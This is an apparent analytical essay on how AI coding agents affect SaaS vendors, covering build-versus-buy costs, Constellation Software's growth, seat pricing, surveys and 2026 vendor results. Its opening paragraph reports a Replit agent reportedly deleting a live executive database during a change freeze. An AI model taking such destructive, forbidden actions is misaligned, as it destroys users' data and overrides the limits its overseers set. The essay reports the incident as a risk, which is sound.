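Letting agents run live systems also risks data loss. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) based its account on posts by Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent.

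Figma's eight weeks of labelling are a fixed cost, which a large vendor can spread over more customers. If agents halved the $200,000, the large vendor would save $50 a customer and the small one $500, so the gap between their costs per customer would shrink from $900 to $450. The firm building alone would still pay $100,000.

### Tools that need no certificate

Most internal tools never need anything like that budget, because audit reports are meant to convince outsiders. A dashboard that ten colleagues use needs a company login, a backup and somebody who has thought about what data it should hold.

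McKeon (2026), in *The build vs. buy shift*, reports a survey of 817 people who build software at work. In the past year, 60 percent had built something without their IT department's oversight, and only 44 percent tested AI-written code thoroughly before using it. The respondents included customers of Retool, which sells tools for building internal software, so the survey probably overstates how common such building is. It may also understate how many people skip thorough testing, since people tend not to admit it.

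Whether the 40-seat customer should build depends heavily on what a failure would cost. The earlier comparison assumed a cost of $30,000, with a 10 percent chance of failure over three years for the home-made tool and none for the vendor's. If the vendor's tool has a 2 percent chance of an equally costly failure, and the vendor pays no compensation, building is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than about $157,500. A tool that books meeting rooms is very unlikely to do that much damage, but one that stores clients' bank details could easily do so.

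## Specialised products that hold and large platforms that are exposed

Some specialised products would be hard to replace, such as the one that keeps veterinary clinics' controlled-drug registers, which few clinics would swap for a program of their own. Some large platforms keep their customers, but those customers need less of what the platforms sell. Both cases count against the popular claim that AI-assisted coding threatens small products more than large ones.

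### Why industry rules protect small vendors

Forrester expects vertical vendors to outlast general single-purpose tools if they either handle the complications of one industry, such as healthcare or manufacturing, or control data nobody else has. It forecasts that spending on vertical software will grow from $133.5 billion in 2025 to $194 billion in 2029.

That is growth of about 10 percent a year. In the same article, Forrester forecasts that SaaS spending as a whole will grow from $318 billion to $576 billion, or 16 percent a year. Vertical software may therefore be safer even if most of the growth is elsewhere. Forrester's examples are also large, so they support the case for specialised products better than the case for small ones. They are the medical-records systems Epic and Cerner, and IQVIA, which sells data and software to drug companies.

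The same protection could work for a small vendor. Suppose a veterinary clinic pays $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, for its drug register. The rules on what the register must record change from time to time, and reading the changes, updating the program and testing it takes 30 hours a year. At $100 an hour, a clinic with its own program would spend $3,000 a year on this work alone. A vendor with 500 clinics spends the same $3,000, or $6 a clinic.

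Agents can also read regulations. If they cut the 30 hours to 10, and other upkeep takes an hour a month, the clinic's own register costs $2,200 a year and saves it $200. But the owner then has to answer to the inspector for software that nobody else has checked.

Low prices also protect the vendor against rivals. A newcomer charging $120 a month would save the clinic $960 a year. If moving the records and training the staff costs $2,000, the clinic needs 25 months to recover the expense, so the owner will probably not consider switching. But a low price protects a vendor only when moving costs something or mistakes are expensive. Screen Studio is also cheap, but a customer can replace it with a free program in an afternoon.

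### Constellation Software in 2026

Constellation Software, based in Toronto, buys vertical software companies and keeps them. It has bought more than 500, with products ranging from golf-course management to public-transport scheduling, according to Quartr's *Constellation Software Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Constellation Software (2026) reported revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Its results are the closest thing to a public record of how several hundred niche vendors are doing.

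Most of Constellation Software's growth comes from acquisitions, so the table shows organic growth, which compares each business with its own revenue a year earlier. The figures cover maintenance and other recurring revenue, after currency effects, and come from the company's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2026). Altera, which sells records systems to hospitals and large medical practices, is listed separately because it distorts the total.

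| Quarter | Without Altera | Altera | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| July–September 2025 | 5% | −10% | 4% |
| October–December 2025 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| January–March 2026 | 4% | −6% | 4% |
| April–June 2026 | 4% | −19% | 2% |

Recurring revenue grew 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5 percent without the American healthcare businesses, according to Quartr. The adjusted figure is at the bottom of the 5 to 7 percent range the company has cited since 2016. Niche vendors as a group are not collapsing, but their growth has slowed a little since coding agents arrived.

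Constellation Software's management told investors in March 2026 that AI had neither increased nor reduced organic revenue and had not made it harder to raise prices, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Constellation Software 4Q'25 Update*. At the annual meeting in May, the company's president, Mark Miller, said it had seen no customer losses it could attribute to AI, according to The Pursuit of Compounding's *Constellation Software 2026 AGM Update*. Both statements came before the second-quarter results in August, which showed the weakest organic growth in nearly six years, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Constellation Software 2Q'26*.

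Constellation reports organic growth rather than a retention rate, so outsiders can't check the statement about customer losses. Growth of 4 percent could mean that the company lost customers worth 4 percent of revenue and added 8 percent through price rises and new sales, or that it lost 10 percent and added 14. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, new sales exceed losses by only about 1 percent of revenue.

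Altera's falling revenue doesn't fit Forrester's argument well, because hospital records are specialised, regulated and hard to move. About $17 million of the second-quarter fall came from one-off items in the previous year's figures, but revenue would still have dropped by roughly 15 percent without them. A hospital that leaves Altera still needs a records system and most likely buys one from a larger vendor such as Epic. Regulation keeps hospitals from building their own software but doesn't tie them to a particular seller.

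The same accounts contain a possible early sign of competition from agents. Customers pay Constellation separately for professional services, which include installation, training and custom programming. Organic revenue from these services has shrunk in every quarter since mid-2024, by 2 to 7 percent at first and by 5 percent in each of the three quarters to June 2026. Custom programming is the part of a niche vendor's business that customers can most easily hand to an agent. But the decline started before agents worked well, so they can't fully explain it.

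Constellation's businesses can use agents as well. According to Expanse Stocks, one of them, ClickDimensions, took a core team off its normal work for four days to build a support agent, which now resolves 82 percent of first-line requests without human help. Lumine, a group of Constellation companies, told shareholders that it had cut a development cycle from months to hours, yet its recurring revenue grew only 1 percent organically in the second quarter. Faster coding does little for growth if customers aren't waiting for more features.

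MarketBeat reports that Constellation puts productivity gains into its products instead of wider margins, and that it now considers AI when deciding which companies to buy. Its accounts show few signs of savings. Pay for research and development staff was 13.9 percent of revenue in the second quarter, down from 14.2 percent a year earlier.

All these figures are averages, which can obscure a few vendors that agents have ruined, so it helps to check Constellation's write-offs on businesses that missed their targets. These were $16 million in the first half of 2026, up from $11 million a year earlier, on revenue of $6.5 billion. That is a tiny share, though write-offs tend to come late. Constellation also looks to buy software that customers can't work without, so its results are evidence about niche products deeply embedded in an industry, and we can learn very little from them about screen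 recorders.

### Fewer seats at the same customer

If the 1,000-seat customer, which pays $150 a month for each seat, cuts 20 percent of its seats because agents now do some of its users' work, its monthly bill falls from $150,000 to $120,000. To restore the original bill, the vendor would have to charge $187.50 for each of the remaining 800 seats, an increase of 25 percent.

If a customer cuts a share x of its seats, the vendor has to raise the price per seat by x / (1 − x) to keep the same revenue from that customer. The increase is proportionally larger than the cut because it applies to fewer seats.

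| Cut in seats | Price rise needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

Whether the vendor can raise its price that far depends on its rivals and on switching costs. Suppose an equally good rival charges $120 a seat per month, and agents have halved the cost of switching from $3,000 to $1,500 a seat. Over a three-year contract, the customer would save money by leaving at any price above about $162, so the vendor can't charge $187.50. At the original switching cost, the limit would have been about $203, and the vendor could have charged $187.50. Losing seats while migration gets cheaper is therefore much harder for a platform to cope with than either change alone.

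The customer could afford the higher price. If it no longer employs the 200 people, and each cost $80,000 a year, it saves $16 million a year on pay and only $360,000 on seats. If the vendor's own agents did the work for a tenth of the saved pay, the vendor would collect $1.6 million a year, more than four times the seat revenue it lost. But OpenAI, Anthropic and many start-ups can bid for the same work, and the customer has no reason to buy the agent from the company that sold it the seats.

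### Agents that use the platform as a database

The market research firm IDC (2025) forecast that SaaS applications would supply their own agents and also act as systems of record, supplying data to other companies' agents. A platform earns much less from supplying data if customers credit the outside agent and direct their new spending to it.

OpenAI launched Frontier, its platform for business agents, on 5 February 2026. According to Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors, OpenAI presented it as a layer that runs on top of Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow. For example, a salesperson could tell such an agent that Harlow Foods wants to move its delivery to Thursday, and the agent would update the CRM. The salesperson would not open Salesforce or see its buttons for other products.

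This makes the platform easier to leave. Staff training accounted for $410,000 of the $1.71 million that the 1,000-seat customer would spend on an agent-assisted move. If employees work only through the agent, the customer saves that money, and the premium that lock-in supports falls from $47.50 a seat to about $36. The customer still has to move its permissions, business rules and connections.

Vendors can slow outside agents by restricting their access to data, as Slack has done. They could also have a decent business as the layer underneath customers' own applications. The Phoenix Architecture's *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* (2026) predicts that a typical SaaS company may run "one service underneath ten thousand different applications". The vendor would host and secure the authoritative data, keep up with changes in regulation and provide customer support, while each customer had its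 own screens and workflows on top. Customers would still pay for most of what is hard to build, but how much they would pay is unclear because nobody has yet sold a CRM this way on a large scale.

### Replacing one module and keeping the core

Some marketing teams have begun to replace parts of their software while keeping the rest, much as Klotz expects large firms to do. In a survey described by chiefmartec, 30.1 percent said they were replacing SaaS functions with AI, and 85.4 percent were using AI to improve functions they already had.

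How much a customer saves by replacing one module of a platform depends on how the vendor prices the rest. Suppose $25 of the $150 monthly seat price pays for a module that handles support tickets. Over three years, the 1,000-seat customer pays $900,000 for that module, and a home-made replacement costs $300,000. If the vendor takes the full $25 off the price, the customer saves $600,000 by building. If the vendor takes off only $5, the customer would save $180,000 in fees, less than the replacement costs, so it keeps the module. The vendor of a large platform can therefore keep customers on a weak module by charging almost as much for the platform without it.

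When a customer replaces a module, the platform loses the fee, and its core also becomes a little easier to replace. Harlow's complaints now sit in the customer's own ticket system, so there is less history to move if the customer later changes its CRM. There are also fewer connections to rebuild. Suppose the ticket module accounted for ten of the platform's 40 connections and the new tool needs only one, which leaves 31. If agents rebuild each connection correctly 98 percent of the time, the chance that they rebuild all of them correctly rises from 45 to 53 percent.

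Other platforms may pick up these customers. In October, Work4Flow (2026) announced a 90-day programme that moves companies from Salesforce to ServiceNow's CRM, along with their data and its structure. If a move took only 90 days, a customer could wait for its renewal quote before deciding and still leave before the contract ended. The announcement is advertising for Work4Flow's own service, and 90 days looks optimistic for a company with thousands of users and ten years of accumulated special cases.

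### AI-native rivals

A start-up that wants to replace a CRM has to reproduce much of it, and agents were bad at building whole business systems in the *SaaSBench* tests. Starting on top of the CRM is easier. A start-up might sell an agent that reads the customer's records from Salesforce, listens to sales calls, writes summaries and suggests the next step. After two years, the start-up's product would hold the only full account of what clients said. Managers would rely on it for forecasts, and it would have become the system of record for that part of the work.

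IDC expected venture capital and the fastest growth to move to companies like this, but they have weaknesses too. Sacra's *RIP AI Slides 2022-2026* describes how presentation generators such as Gamma and Tome did well as standalone products at first, before Claude, ChatGPT, Figma, Canva and Microsoft 365 all added the same function. Median one-month retention for this kind of one-off creation was 14 percent. An AI-native product that only generates something is as easy to leave as the niche tools it competes with.

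Incumbents may also buy successful AI-native firms. Forrester points to NiCE, a maker of call-centre software, which bought the conversational-AI company Cognigy. Buying a rival costs money but keeps the customers, so AI-native firms will probably hurt some platforms' profits before their customer counts.

### How the platforms are replying

The most direct response for a large platform is to sell an AI agent itself. In October 2026 Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, made its AI product Sana the place where customers do that work (Dotson, 2026, *Workday makes Sana its new home for AI-driven HR and finance*). If employees talk to Workday's assistant instead of OpenAI's, Workday keeps its direct contact with them. Forrester thinks vendors like this have advantages that AI companies will find hard to copy, including consulting partners and data from many customers for comparison.

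Vendors are also changing what they charge for. Salesforce was testing a new pricing model in September, according to The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026). Forrester expects contracts to shift from seats to consumption and, in some cases, to results. Some vendors already sell credits that customers can spend on either seats or agents, so a customer that drops 200 seats has already committed the money and is likely to spend it on the vendor's agents.

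Charging by use can restore revenue without restoring profit. The 200 lost seats brought in $30,000 a month. If each seat cost the vendor $10 a month to serve, together they contributed $28,000 a month to profit. Suppose the vendor's agent now handles 50,000 support requests a month, and each costs 40 cents in AI model fees.

| Price per request | Monthly revenue | Monthly contribution |
|---|---|---|
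| 60 cents | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 96 cents | $48,000 | $28,000 |

At 60 cents the vendor's sales are unchanged, but it loses almost two thirds of the profit it made from those seats. At 96 cents it makes the same profit as before, and the customer pays 60 percent more than it paid for the seats. That may still be much less than the customer saves on pay, but another company's agent might do the job for 50 cents. Falling model prices would help the vendor and its rivals equally.

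Vendors can also use coding agents to cut their own costs. A platform that spends 14 percent of its revenue on development staff, as Constellation does, would save 7 percent of revenue if agents halved that spending. That is about a third of what it would lose if all its customers cut their seats by 20 percent. Coding tools help a platform add features faster, but they can't make up for a large fall in seats.

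The Phoenix Architecture reports a Gartner estimate that agents could put up to $234 billion of enterprise application spending, roughly 20 percent of the total, at risk by 2030. Gartner calls the change more a metamorphosis than an apocalypse. Some of that money would go to the same vendors under another heading, such as credits for agents, so the figure is better read as the amount of spending that could shift than as a forecast of losses.

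### Selland's sequence and how to test it

Selland expects these pressures to reach personal productivity software first. He already uses Claude for slides, documents, spreadsheets, meetings and design work. He expects systems of record to follow later, one workflow at a time, because a program that touches several organisations takes much longer to make stable and compliant.

Selland doesn't treat the recovery in software shares as evidence against him. He argues that a vendor's economics fail years before its customers leave, and that mistaking a slow decline for no decline is a classic error. He may be right, but his argument is hard to test because healthy revenue fits it as well as falling revenue. He also gives no date for the later stage.

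The evidence for the opening stage is mixed. Anthropic put Claude inside Excel and PowerPoint in early 2026, and a customer who uses it there still pays Microsoft. Standalone AI slide tools have suffered more so far than PowerPoint, which supports Selland's view that these products are easy to leave but not his view of who loses. The order of the stages is also doubtful, because the enterprise stage has already begun, at least for small firms. Greenleaf and four other small firms gave up their CRM contracts in the first half of 2026, and Sanofi is moving work out of ServiceNow.

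By early 2029, every three-year contract signed before the sell-off of February 2026 will have come up for renewal, which will allow a fair test of Selland's view of personal software. If Microsoft, Adobe and Zoom then have as many paid seats as before, at prices that have kept up with inflation, he is wrong. He is right if their seats or prices have dropped sharply and customers say they moved to an AI company's tools.

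Systems of record need a different measure, because price rises can hide the losses. Suppose a platform handles ten equally valuable workflows for a customer and loses one each year. To keep its revenue level, it has to charge 11 percent above the original price for the remaining workflows after one year, 25 percent after two and 43 percent after three. Revenue could look fine for a year or two. The number of modules each customer buys would fall straight away, so investors should ask vendors for that figure.

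Selland would be wrong about systems of record if, after two rounds of renewals, large customers were still buying as many modules from their main platform as they do now and paying as much for them in real terms. He would also be wrong if the lost workflows mostly went to other large platforms, because customers would still be renting their systems of record from big vendors even if, for example, Salesforce shrank and ServiceNow grew.

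## What purchases, revenue and share prices show so far

If coding agents hurt small vendors more than large ones, customers should be skipping small products, and the companies that sell them should be losing revenue or cutting prices. Both effects are hard to observe, because a firm that builds its own room-booking tool doesn't announce that it decided against a subscription, and most makers of niche products are private companies that publish no accounts. Surveys, national statistics, listed vendors' results and share prices provide partial evidence.

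### Four surveys of buyers and builders

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. They asked whether the respondent's organisation had skipped buying any product or feature because its own staff could build it with coding agents. Among the nearly nine in ten respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, 32 percent said yes. If none of the other organisations skipped a purchase for this reason, the overall share would be about 28 percent.

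Products and features count equally in this question, so a bank that drops its plan to buy a new customer system and a shop that decides not to pay $10 a month for an extra report would both answer yes. The figure could also be too low, because one person answers for each organisation and, in a large company, may not know what other departments decided against buying.

The results by industry only partly fit the idea that regulated firms will keep buying software. Technology companies had the highest share at 41 percent, followed by healthcare at 39 percent, while insurers (19 percent) and public bodies (17 percent) had the lowest. But only 47 people answered for healthcare, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 53 percent. Hospitals also run many programs that no regulator inspects.

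McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it gains when they start ambitious projects. Tinkoff's co-author Lieven Van der Veken nevertheless warns that companies shouldn't build everything themselves. In the survey, nearly half of the 92 respondents who credited AI with a large effect on profits had skipped a purchase, compared with 31 percent of the rest. But they were also about three times as likely to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, which is another reason for caution.

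Retool has a more direct interest because it sells tools for building internal software, and its customers were among the 817 builders it surveyed in late 2025. McKeon reports that 35 percent had replaced at least one SaaS tool with something they built, but elsewhere in the article says they had replaced some of a tool's functions. A team that wrote its own weekly report instead of using the one in its project software would fit only the second, looser description.

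Respondents also most often named workflow automation (35 percent) and internal administration tools (33 percent) as the software most at risk of replacement, as one would expect from the argument about simple products. A quarter chose customer systems, but the survey grouped these with form builders, which are among the easiest tools to replace.

McKeon describes two companies that built their own tools. ClickUp, which sells productivity software, saved $200,000 a year on automation products. Harmonic, a start-up database, rebuilt a $20,000-a-year product because that was faster than waiting for the vendor's support staff. It built the replacement inside Retool, so it still relied on a software vendor.

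EY (2026), another consulting firm, commissioned a poll of 534 American executives at senior vice-president level or above, which ran from 24 April to 17 May. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 87 percent said they had deployed or were piloting programmes to build software in-house with AI, and 72 percent said that problems with such software were slowing their progress. A single team trying a coding agent for a month would count towards the 87 percent. The obstacles executives named most often included compliance, security and staff building tools without the IT department's knowledge, which are problems EY sells advice on.

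Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers with no obvious stake in whether companies build or buy software, surveyed developers in 2026. Malo and colleagues report that 13,338 respondents built software for use inside their organisations. Of these, 77.3 percent wrote small scripts, 63.0 percent wrote tools for their team, and 18.6 percent said they were replacing paid vendors. Most in-house building therefore added something the company had not been buying. The respondents chose to take part, and all of them already worked somewhere with people who could write software.

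### Why the surveys don't form a trend

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKeon | Late 2025 | Builders, including Retool customers | Replaced some functions of a SaaS tool | 35% |
| EY | April–May 2026 | US executives at firms investing in AI | Piloted or deployed in-house AI-built software | 87% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | People at organisations using AI | Skipped buying a product or feature | 32% |
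| Stack Overflow | 2026 | Developers who build in-house | Were replacing paid vendors | 18.6% |

The differences among the first three rows come mostly from who answered and what counted as in-house building, so the rows should not be read as a time series in which building more than doubled by May and then collapsed within weeks. Answers to similar questions about returns on AI can differ just as widely. In EY's poll, 98 percent of executives at firms investing in AI reported a positive return from it, but only 37 percent of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed at about the same time credited AI with any contribution to operating profit.

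Retool found that 78 percent of builders expected to build more of their own tools in 2026, and 82 percent of executives surveyed by EY expected seat pricing to matter less in their industry within five years. Some earlier survey forecasts about AI were too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year, but a year later 14 percent said it had. Similarly, 35 percent of EY's respondents had planned a year earlier to spend at least $10 million on AI, and 23 percent now do.

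Even the reported actions are weak evidence of how many purchases vendors are losing. If a company makes 40 decisions a year about buying or renewing software, and each has a 1 percent chance of ending with the company building the tool itself, the chance of at least one such outcome is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. So McKinsey's figure is consistent with customers choosing to build in one decision out of a hundred.

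The amount of money involved is even less certain. The average organisation that Zylo tracks spends $55.7 million a year on SaaS. If 32 percent of such organisations each skipped one tool costing $12,000 a year, vendors would lose less than 0.01 percent of that spending. If each skipped a $1 million annual contract instead, the loss would be about 0.6 percent.

Malo and colleagues suggest measuring a trend by asking a similar group Stack Overflow's question again by 2028, using 18.6 percent as the starting point.

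### Software in the US national accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides companies' software investment into packaged products, custom work by outside developers and programs companies write themselves. If companies were replacing vendors with their own programs on a large scale, the in-house share should be rising.

| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 46.3% | 49.6% |
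| Custom, from outside developers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| In-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Malo and colleagues report the shares of packaged and in-house software, and the remainder is custom software. The packaged share rose by 3.3 percentage points, 2.6 of which came from custom software. Outside developers may be losing work to agents before software vendors do, although companies were also moving from custom systems to standard cloud products long before agents arrived.

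Freelance marketplaces are under similar pressure. Malo and colleagues found that Fiverr, where customers hire people for small jobs, had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and that its marketplace revenue fell 15.5 percent. Fiverr's management partly blamed AI. Active clients fell 4.1 percent at Upwork, a marketplace for larger projects. Both sites sell design, writing and many other services besides programming, so the figures aren't specific to software.

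The in-house series could easily miss software built by agents, because the statisticians value a program by what the company pays the developers who write it. If a company's ten developers, each earning $150,000, wrote three tools in 2024 and twelve in 2026, the recorded investment would be $1.5 million in both years. If the company then dismissed two of them because agents could do their work, the recorded investment would fall to $1.2 million even though the company was producing more software than before. A tool that an accountant makes with an agent wouldn't count at all.

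A cancelled subscription should lower spending on packaged software, but small losses are hard to detect. If customers had replaced 1 percent of their packaged software, its share in 2025 would have been about 49.35 percent instead of 49.6, a small difference when the share was rising by about 1.1 points a year. If they had replaced 10 percent, the share would have been about 47 percent, cancelling out most of the increase. The data are therefore fairly strong evidence against a large shift to building by 2025, but weak evidence about small shifts. They also don't cover the agents of 2026.

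Employment data are more recent. Malo and colleagues report that American software publishers had 652,900 employees in August 2026, only 1.7 percent below their peak of November 2022. Job advertisements for software developers were 16 percent higher than in January 2025, but still far below their level when ChatGPT appeared. Software companies as a group were not behaving as if they were losing customers. Stable employment could still hide losses at the smallest vendors, because larger ones employ most of the staff.

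### Large platforms in autumn 2026

Salesforce reported record revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to 31 October, 13 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Informatica, a data-management company Salesforce had bought, contributed $470 million. Without Informatica, revenue grew between 8 and 9 percent.

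Salesforce expects revenue to grow by 8 to 10 percent next quarter. Most of the apparent sharp slowdown is due to the timing of its Informatica purchase, which it completed in November 2025. From next quarter onwards, the comparison includes Informatica in nearly all of both years, so the purchase will no longer add much to the growth rate. Underlying growth is probably about the same as before, or a little lower, because the forecast also includes revenue from more recent acquisitions.

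Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that analysts had forecast revenue of $12.34 billion for the next quarter, about 1 percent above the middle of Salesforce's range. They also expected contracted revenue due within a year to grow 11 percent, while Salesforce forecast 9 percent. This measure is a better early warning than revenue because it falls as soon as a customer signs a smaller contract.

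Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable", but the company is also preparing for customers to use them less. It launched a plug-in that lets people update their sales records through ChatGPT, after similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. In the same quarter, Salesforce completed or announced purchases worth about $11.9 billion, including two customer-service automation companies, Fin and Cresta. Buying such firms adds revenue that would otherwise have gone to rivals, but it makes the original product's growth harder to see.

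ServiceNow grew faster, with third-quarter revenue up 20.5 percent to $4.11 billion. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the results, gives a forecast of 21.5 percent subscription growth for the fourth quarter. Net profit fell by about 45 percent, and operating margin dropped from 17 to 9.5 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the margin drop to acquisition costs, so the lower profit is not a sign that customers were leaving. But ServiceNow expects growth in contracted revenue due within a year to slow from 20.5 to 18.5 percent.

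ServiceNow also raised its 2026 target for new annual contracts for AI products to $1.7 billion, about a tenth of its yearly revenue. Some of that money may replace what customers would have spent on other ServiceNow products. Even so, a company that sells this much AI is more than a database for other companies' agents. Sanofi plans to move most of its ServiceNow work elsewhere and save at least $10 million a year, but that is too small to affect these totals.

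### Vendors that sell to small businesses

HubSpot sells customer and marketing software mainly to small and medium-sized firms, and monday.com sells project-management software to teams of all sizes. Both have hundreds of millions of dollars in quarterly revenue, and HubSpot's product is a broad platform, so they don't represent makers of niche products. They are still useful for comparing vendors by customer size.

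| Vendor | Revenue growth, latest quarter | Forecast, next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 13% | 8–10% |
| ServiceNow | 20.5% | 21.5% (subscriptions only) |
| HubSpot | 17% | 12% |
| monday.com | 19% | 14% |

HubSpot's figures come from Byerly's *What HubSpot (HUBS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). monday.com's latest growth figure comes from a Hebrew-language report by חביב ולדהורן, *מאנדיי עקפה את הצפי, המנכ"לים מזכירים* (2026), and its forecast comes from EconoTimes' *monday.com Targets $380 Million to $382 Million in Fiscal 2026’s Final Quarter* (2026).

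The two companies with smaller customers expect revenue growth to slow by about five percentage points in a single quarter. Part of this is caution, since companies prefer to beat their own forecasts. HubSpot had forecast third-quarter revenue of $924.5 million, according to StockStory's *HubSpot’s (NYSE:HUBS) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates But Stock Drops 20.2%* (2026). It took in about $948 million, 2.5 percent more. If it beat its next forecast by as much, revenue would grow by nearly 15 percent instead of 12, still slower than the 17 percent of the third quarter and the 19.8 percent of the second.

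HubSpot's executives blamed tighter budgets and customers who now want to test AI products on their own data before paying. Smaller customers had become more sensitive to price, while larger ones were involving more executives in each purchase. In Byerly's report, HubSpot's executives do not mention customers building their own software, though a vendor has little reason to bring that up with investors. monday.com's founders warned of short-term difficulties caused by the company's own move towards AI.

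HubSpot's chief executive, Yamini Rangan, gave another reason for weak demand. She said AI is changing how buyers find software, and new sources of customers haven't yet made up for the loss. A small firm searching the web for advice on email marketing might once have found a HubSpot article and then tried the product. If an assistant now answers the question, the firm may never see HubSpot's name. This affects any vendor that depends on people finding its website, and a niche vendor with one product and no sales staff probably depends on it most.

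HubSpot may also be an early example of lower prices. It is testing a plan that combines seats with credits for features billed by use. In the Nordic and Benelux countries, where the test began, HubSpot won more customers on its higher-priced plans, but they paid less on average. The company extended the test to new customers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the fourth quarter. The test doesn't show that customers' ability to build their own software is responsible, because rivals and cautious buyers would push HubSpot in this direction anyway.

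HubSpot has nevertheless become more profitable. Its operating margin rose from 2 to 8 percent, or from 20 to 23 percent on its preferred adjusted measure. If competition had already forced prices close to costs, margins would probably be falling. But HubSpot has hired fewer people and cut staff in October, which can raise margins even while prices are under pressure.

### Who is leaving

The most direct test of the claim about small and large products would compare how customer retention has changed since before February 2025 at vendors of different sizes and prices. Suppose that cheap tools lost 30 percent of their customers each year before agents arrived and lose 31 percent now, while large platforms lost 8 percent in both periods. Almost all of the difference between them would have existed before agents, because the small firms that buy cheap tools close more often and have little to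 lose by switching. If the cheap tools' losses had instead risen to 40 percent, agents would be a plausible cause.

Even then, small firms might just be cutting costs. A researcher would therefore need to compare cheap products that an agent can rebuild, such as a $25 room-booking tool, with equally cheap ones that it can't, such as a $25 subscription to licensed market data. Only a larger increase in customer losses among the products that agents can rebuild would suggest that agents were the cause.

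Salesforce and HubSpot allow a rough comparison by customer size. Salesforce was losing about 8 percent of its revenue to customers leaving or spending less when it published its results in December 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). HubSpot retains a percentage of its customers' revenue in the "high 80s" before counting upgrades, so it loses around 12 percent a year. At those rates, without any new sales, Salesforce would have 66 percent of today's revenue after five years and HubSpot 53 percent. The two companies may calculate these losses differently.

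HubSpot's existing customers have not been leaving faster, but they have been buying fewer upgrades. Its net revenue retention was 103 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to CX Today's *HubSpot Increases Customer Base With Multi-Hub Strategy*, and 101 percent a year later. If HubSpot kept 88 percent of revenue before upgrades in both periods, upgrades added 15 points in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

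The purchases that McKinsey asked about would appear in HubSpot's upgrade sales. If a customer writes its own reporting tool instead of buying another module, HubSpot loses the upgrade but keeps the customer. Byerly reports that sales of additional modules and higher-priced editions were weak, while customers were still adding seats. Tight budgets would produce the same pattern, so HubSpot's figures alone don't show whether customers are building their own tools or doing without. The growth in seats counts against the idea that agents are already reducing the number of people who use such software, at least among firms the size of HubSpot's customers.

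Net customer growth has fallen more sharply. After subtracting customers lost, HubSpot gained 10,900 customers in the third quarter of 2025, 7,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and 5,300 in the third. The fall of 5,600 over the year could mean fewer arrivals, more departures or both. HubSpot's finance chief, Kate Bueker, said that smaller customers affect the count disproportionately.

Revenue retention could hide the loss of many small customers. Suppose HubSpot lost an additional 5,600 customers every quarter, each paying $600 a year, compared with around $12,000 for its average customer. After a year, it would have lost 22,400 additional customers but only about $13 million in annual revenue, or 0.35 percent of its total. The number of customers lost is therefore a better measure for anyone interested in small customers or cheap products, but vendors publish it less often.

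Longer contracts can also make customers look more loyal than they are. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had extended contracts for all types of customer. Suppose a vendor's customers sign two-year contracts, so half its revenue comes up for renewal each year, and customers who account for 16 percent of that half leave. The vendor loses 8 percent of its revenue a year. If it moves everyone to three-year contracts, only a third of its revenue comes up for renewal each year, and the loss falls to 5.3 percent, even though customers are just as likely to leave when they can. Longer contracts give the vendor time to improve its product, but they make retention figures a worse measure of whether customers want to stay.

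### A year of software share prices

Software shares had lost about a quarter of their value by late February 2026. They reached new highs for the year in October, then fell sharply again in November.

Some companies lost a large part of their value while they were still growing.

| Company | When | Fall in share price | Revenue growth just reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | 5 August, after results | 20.2% | 19.8% |
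| ServiceNow | 29 October | More than 24% | 20.5% |
| monday.com | Start of year to 9 November | 40% | 19% |
| Salesforce | 2 December, after hours | More than 10% | 13% |

The share price falls don't correspond to the size of the vendor or its customers. ServiceNow, which sells to some of the largest companies in the world, lost more in a day than HubSpot did. On the day ServiceNow fell, Workday lost more than 6 percent, Salesforce more than 4 percent and SAP more than 1 percent, according to 钛媒体's Chinese-language news item *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Investors treated ServiceNow's results as evidence about the other companies, perhaps correctly, since a customer that needs fewer seats in one system may need fewer in others.

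Share prices respond to the difference between results and expectations. HubSpot's second-quarter sales were 1.5 percent above analysts' estimates, but its forecast for the following quarter was 1.8 percent below them, and the forecast mattered more to its share price. Similarly, monday.com's shares fell after it beat estimates in November (StockStory, *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops*, 2026).

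A standard formula for the value of a share explains why such small changes have large effects:

Price = D / (r − g)

A share's price can be estimated as D / (r − g), where D is the cash shareholders will receive next year, r is the yearly return they require, and g is the long-run growth rate they expect for that cash. If D is $4, r is 9 percent and g is 5 percent, the share is worth $100. If investors lower their estimate of long-run growth to 4.6 percent, the price falls to about $91, a drop similar to Salesforce's in December. Salesforce could therefore lose about a tenth of its market value even if no customer had cancelled.

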